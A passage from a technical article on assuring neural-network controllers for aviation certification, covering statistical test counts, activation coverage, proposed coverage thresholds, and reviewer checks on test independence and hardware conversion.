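| 1 in 1 billion | $2.8 \times 10^{-13}$ | 10.8 trillion | 16 years |

These times assume that a program can judge each advisory almost instantly. That is realistic for a rule such as "never output 'clear of conflict' in this situation". If a person has to decide what the right advisory was, even 10.8 million tests are too many to run.

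Most flight hours contain no close encounter, so the applicant may prefer to test only encounters. Suppose a controller meets one intruder every ten flight hours and gives 40 advisories each time. The target then allows a wrong advisory in 1% of encounters, and about 300 clean simulated encounters (12,000 advisories) are enough if the applicant separately shows that the controller does nothing harmful when no intruder is near. The reduction in testing depends entirely on the assumed encounter rate, so the reviewer should ask for traffic data that support it.

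A zero-failure criterion can also reject a good controller. If the true failure probability is a tenth of the limit, 10.8 million tests still produce at least one failure about 26% of the time. The applicant could instead propose 17.1 million tests with at most one failure, which gives the same 95% confidence and passes the good controller 92% of the time. The applicant has to choose between these plans before testing starts, because anyone who extends a run after seeing a failure gets an extra chance to pass. The authority may still want a remedy for the failing input, and if the remedy is retraining, the test count restarts from zero.

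### Where activation coverage is useful

None of these calculations uses a coverage score, but activation measurements can still help the tester. The most useful is probably a count of the tests that activated each neuron. Usman and colleagues built a tool that reports these counts, partly because two test sets can have the same total coverage while exercising the neurons very unevenly. After 500 random tests on the small controller, $h_1$ and $h_2$ have each been active in about 250, and $h_3$ in only two or three. The tester can work out that $h_3$ needs inputs that sum to more than 1.8, and draw extra tests from that corner of the input space.

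Coverage can also help a tester choose between test sets of the same size. Usman and colleagues made sets of 800 images of handwritten digits, some with only one digit and others with up to ten. The network's accuracy was between 95% and 98% on all of them, so it did not show that some sets were much narrower. Eleven of the 14 coverage measures they computed were highest on the set with all ten digits. Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero was 100% even for a single digit, so it could not be higher for all ten.

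In the same experiment, the measures responded less reliably to inputs that trigger faults. The researchers trained a network to misread any image with a small white square in the corner, then replaced up to a tenth of a test set with such images. Only five of the 14 measures rose, and four fell. A higher score is therefore decent evidence that a test set is more varied, but weak evidence that it contains the inputs that make a network fail.

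Coverage can reveal dead neurons. Usman and colleagues point out that if no test activates a neuron, either the network doesn't need it and developers can remove it, or the tests are inadequate. Developers should remove the neuron only after proving that no permitted input can activate it. Otherwise, the removal could change the controller's output on inputs that the tests missed.

### Should a coverage threshold be mandatory?

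The strongest case for a mandatory threshold is practical. Anyone who has the network and the test inputs can recompute a coverage score, usually with little computation, and two auditors who use the same definition will get the same score. Auditors already know the idea from statement coverage and MC/DC. Usman and colleagues expect structural measures to have a better chance of entering certification procedures because they resemble these established measures. Sun and colleagues say their criteria are hard to satisfy fully but feasible to compute.

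A threshold would also stop an applicant from submitting thousands of nearly identical tests. High coverage doesn't prove safety, but that alone is no reason to reject a threshold, since aviation authorities require MC/DC even though it doesn't prove that software is correct.

A stronger objection to the criterion is that applicants will write tests to meet the target. Structural coverage under DO-178C is informative because engineers don't write the tests to raise it. If a tool generates inputs specifically to activate the missing neurons, a high score shows only that the tool worked. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on a single measure is likely to produce "systems which meet acceptance criteria but exhibit unintended behaviour".

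Nobody has a well-supported number to use as the threshold. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel worked through the level D objectives for the Runway Sign Classifier, a hypothetical system that finds airport signs in camera images. They listed neuron coverage among the options for higher levels but said that researchers still had to work out how it maps to those levels. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) addressed level C and found no relevant coverage metric for their networks. They instead used two dissimilar networks, with a monitor that blocks the output when they disagree. Of the 23 additional objectives they analysed, they met 14 directly and four by testing the model instead of the final code. They justified the remaining five, including statement coverage, by pointing to this design.

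Requiring applicants to report activation coverage would be better than requiring them to meet a threshold. The applicant would calculate coverage on the random tests, which were not selected for the activations they produce, and then explain why each inactive neuron stayed inactive. This keeps the most useful part of structural coverage, the investigation of gaps, and removes most of the incentive to inflate the score.

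### The reviewer's checks

A reviewer should first ask who chose each threshold and when. EASA's *MLEAP Final report*, produced by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis (EASA, 2024), recommends a development process in which developers define what counts as acceptable before they train and evaluate the network. The level D study of the sign classifier set its pass mark of 95% precision in the requirements, but Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that they picked their system-level numbers arbitrarily. Arbitrary numbers are fine for a demonstration, but a real applicant would have to derive them from the safety assessment.

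In the level C study, Dmitriev and colleagues set the monitor's threshold after looking at the test data, and chose it to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. The threshold is therefore not based on a limit on wrong signs, and the same data can't independently confirm the availability. Recalculating published figures can also reveal errors. The study reports a standard deviation of 0.54 for the overlap between the two networks' outputs, which is impossible for a quantity between 0 and 1. The fitted distribution implies about 0.15.

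The reviewer should then check the denominator of a coverage score by asking which neurons or regions the applicant left out and whether there is a proof that no permitted input can reach them. A failure rate needs similar scrutiny, because an average over all conditions can hide a poorly tested one. The data for the level C classifier include 552 images, of which only 48 show snow. Even if all 48 were independent test images and the system passed on every one, its failure rate in snow could be as high as 6%.

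Independence from the training data is harder to verify. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to have no access to the verification data, and they want the team to log how it ensured this. For more critical systems, they suggest using separate people or organisations for development and verification. Keeping the training and test data in separate files isn't always enough. In the level D study, the researchers generated images by moving a simulated camera around signs at four airports, then shuffled the images and set aside 30% for testing. The training and test sets could therefore have contained views of the same sign from slightly different positions. Holding back a whole airport for testing would have been stricter.

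A controller trained by reinforcement learning may have no fixed training set to compare with. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to such controllers, notes that the reward function influences which states the controller explores. The reviewer would need a record of the states the controller visited during training.

The log should also include every failed test run, because applicants can reuse a test set until the network passes. The sign classifier initially did worse on its test data than on its validation data, so Dmitriev and colleagues examined the failures, corrected the data and retrained until it reached the required precision. This is sensible development, but the final precision of over 99% is no longer an independent estimate. They also tested the network on 50 real images and then used them for further training, so those images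 can't be used to test the retrained network.

A fresh test set for each attempt doesn't completely solve the problem. If ten versions of a controller are all exactly at the failure limit, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To allow for ten attempts, the applicant in the numerical example would need about 19 million tests per attempt instead of 10.8 million.

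The last check is whether the tested network is the one that will fly. Agogino and colleagues warn that the randomness of training can mask errors from converting a network for the target hardware, and they recommend repeating the evaluation on the test data after conversion. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the trained network and the final code on the same inputs and compare the outputs. They didn't do this in their own study, which covered only the model.

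Back-to-back testing takes little effort because nobody has to know the right answer. Suppose the conversion rounds the constant −1.8 in the small controller to −1.75. The two versions then differ on 0.78% of the square, so they would disagree on about 23 of 3,000 random inputs.
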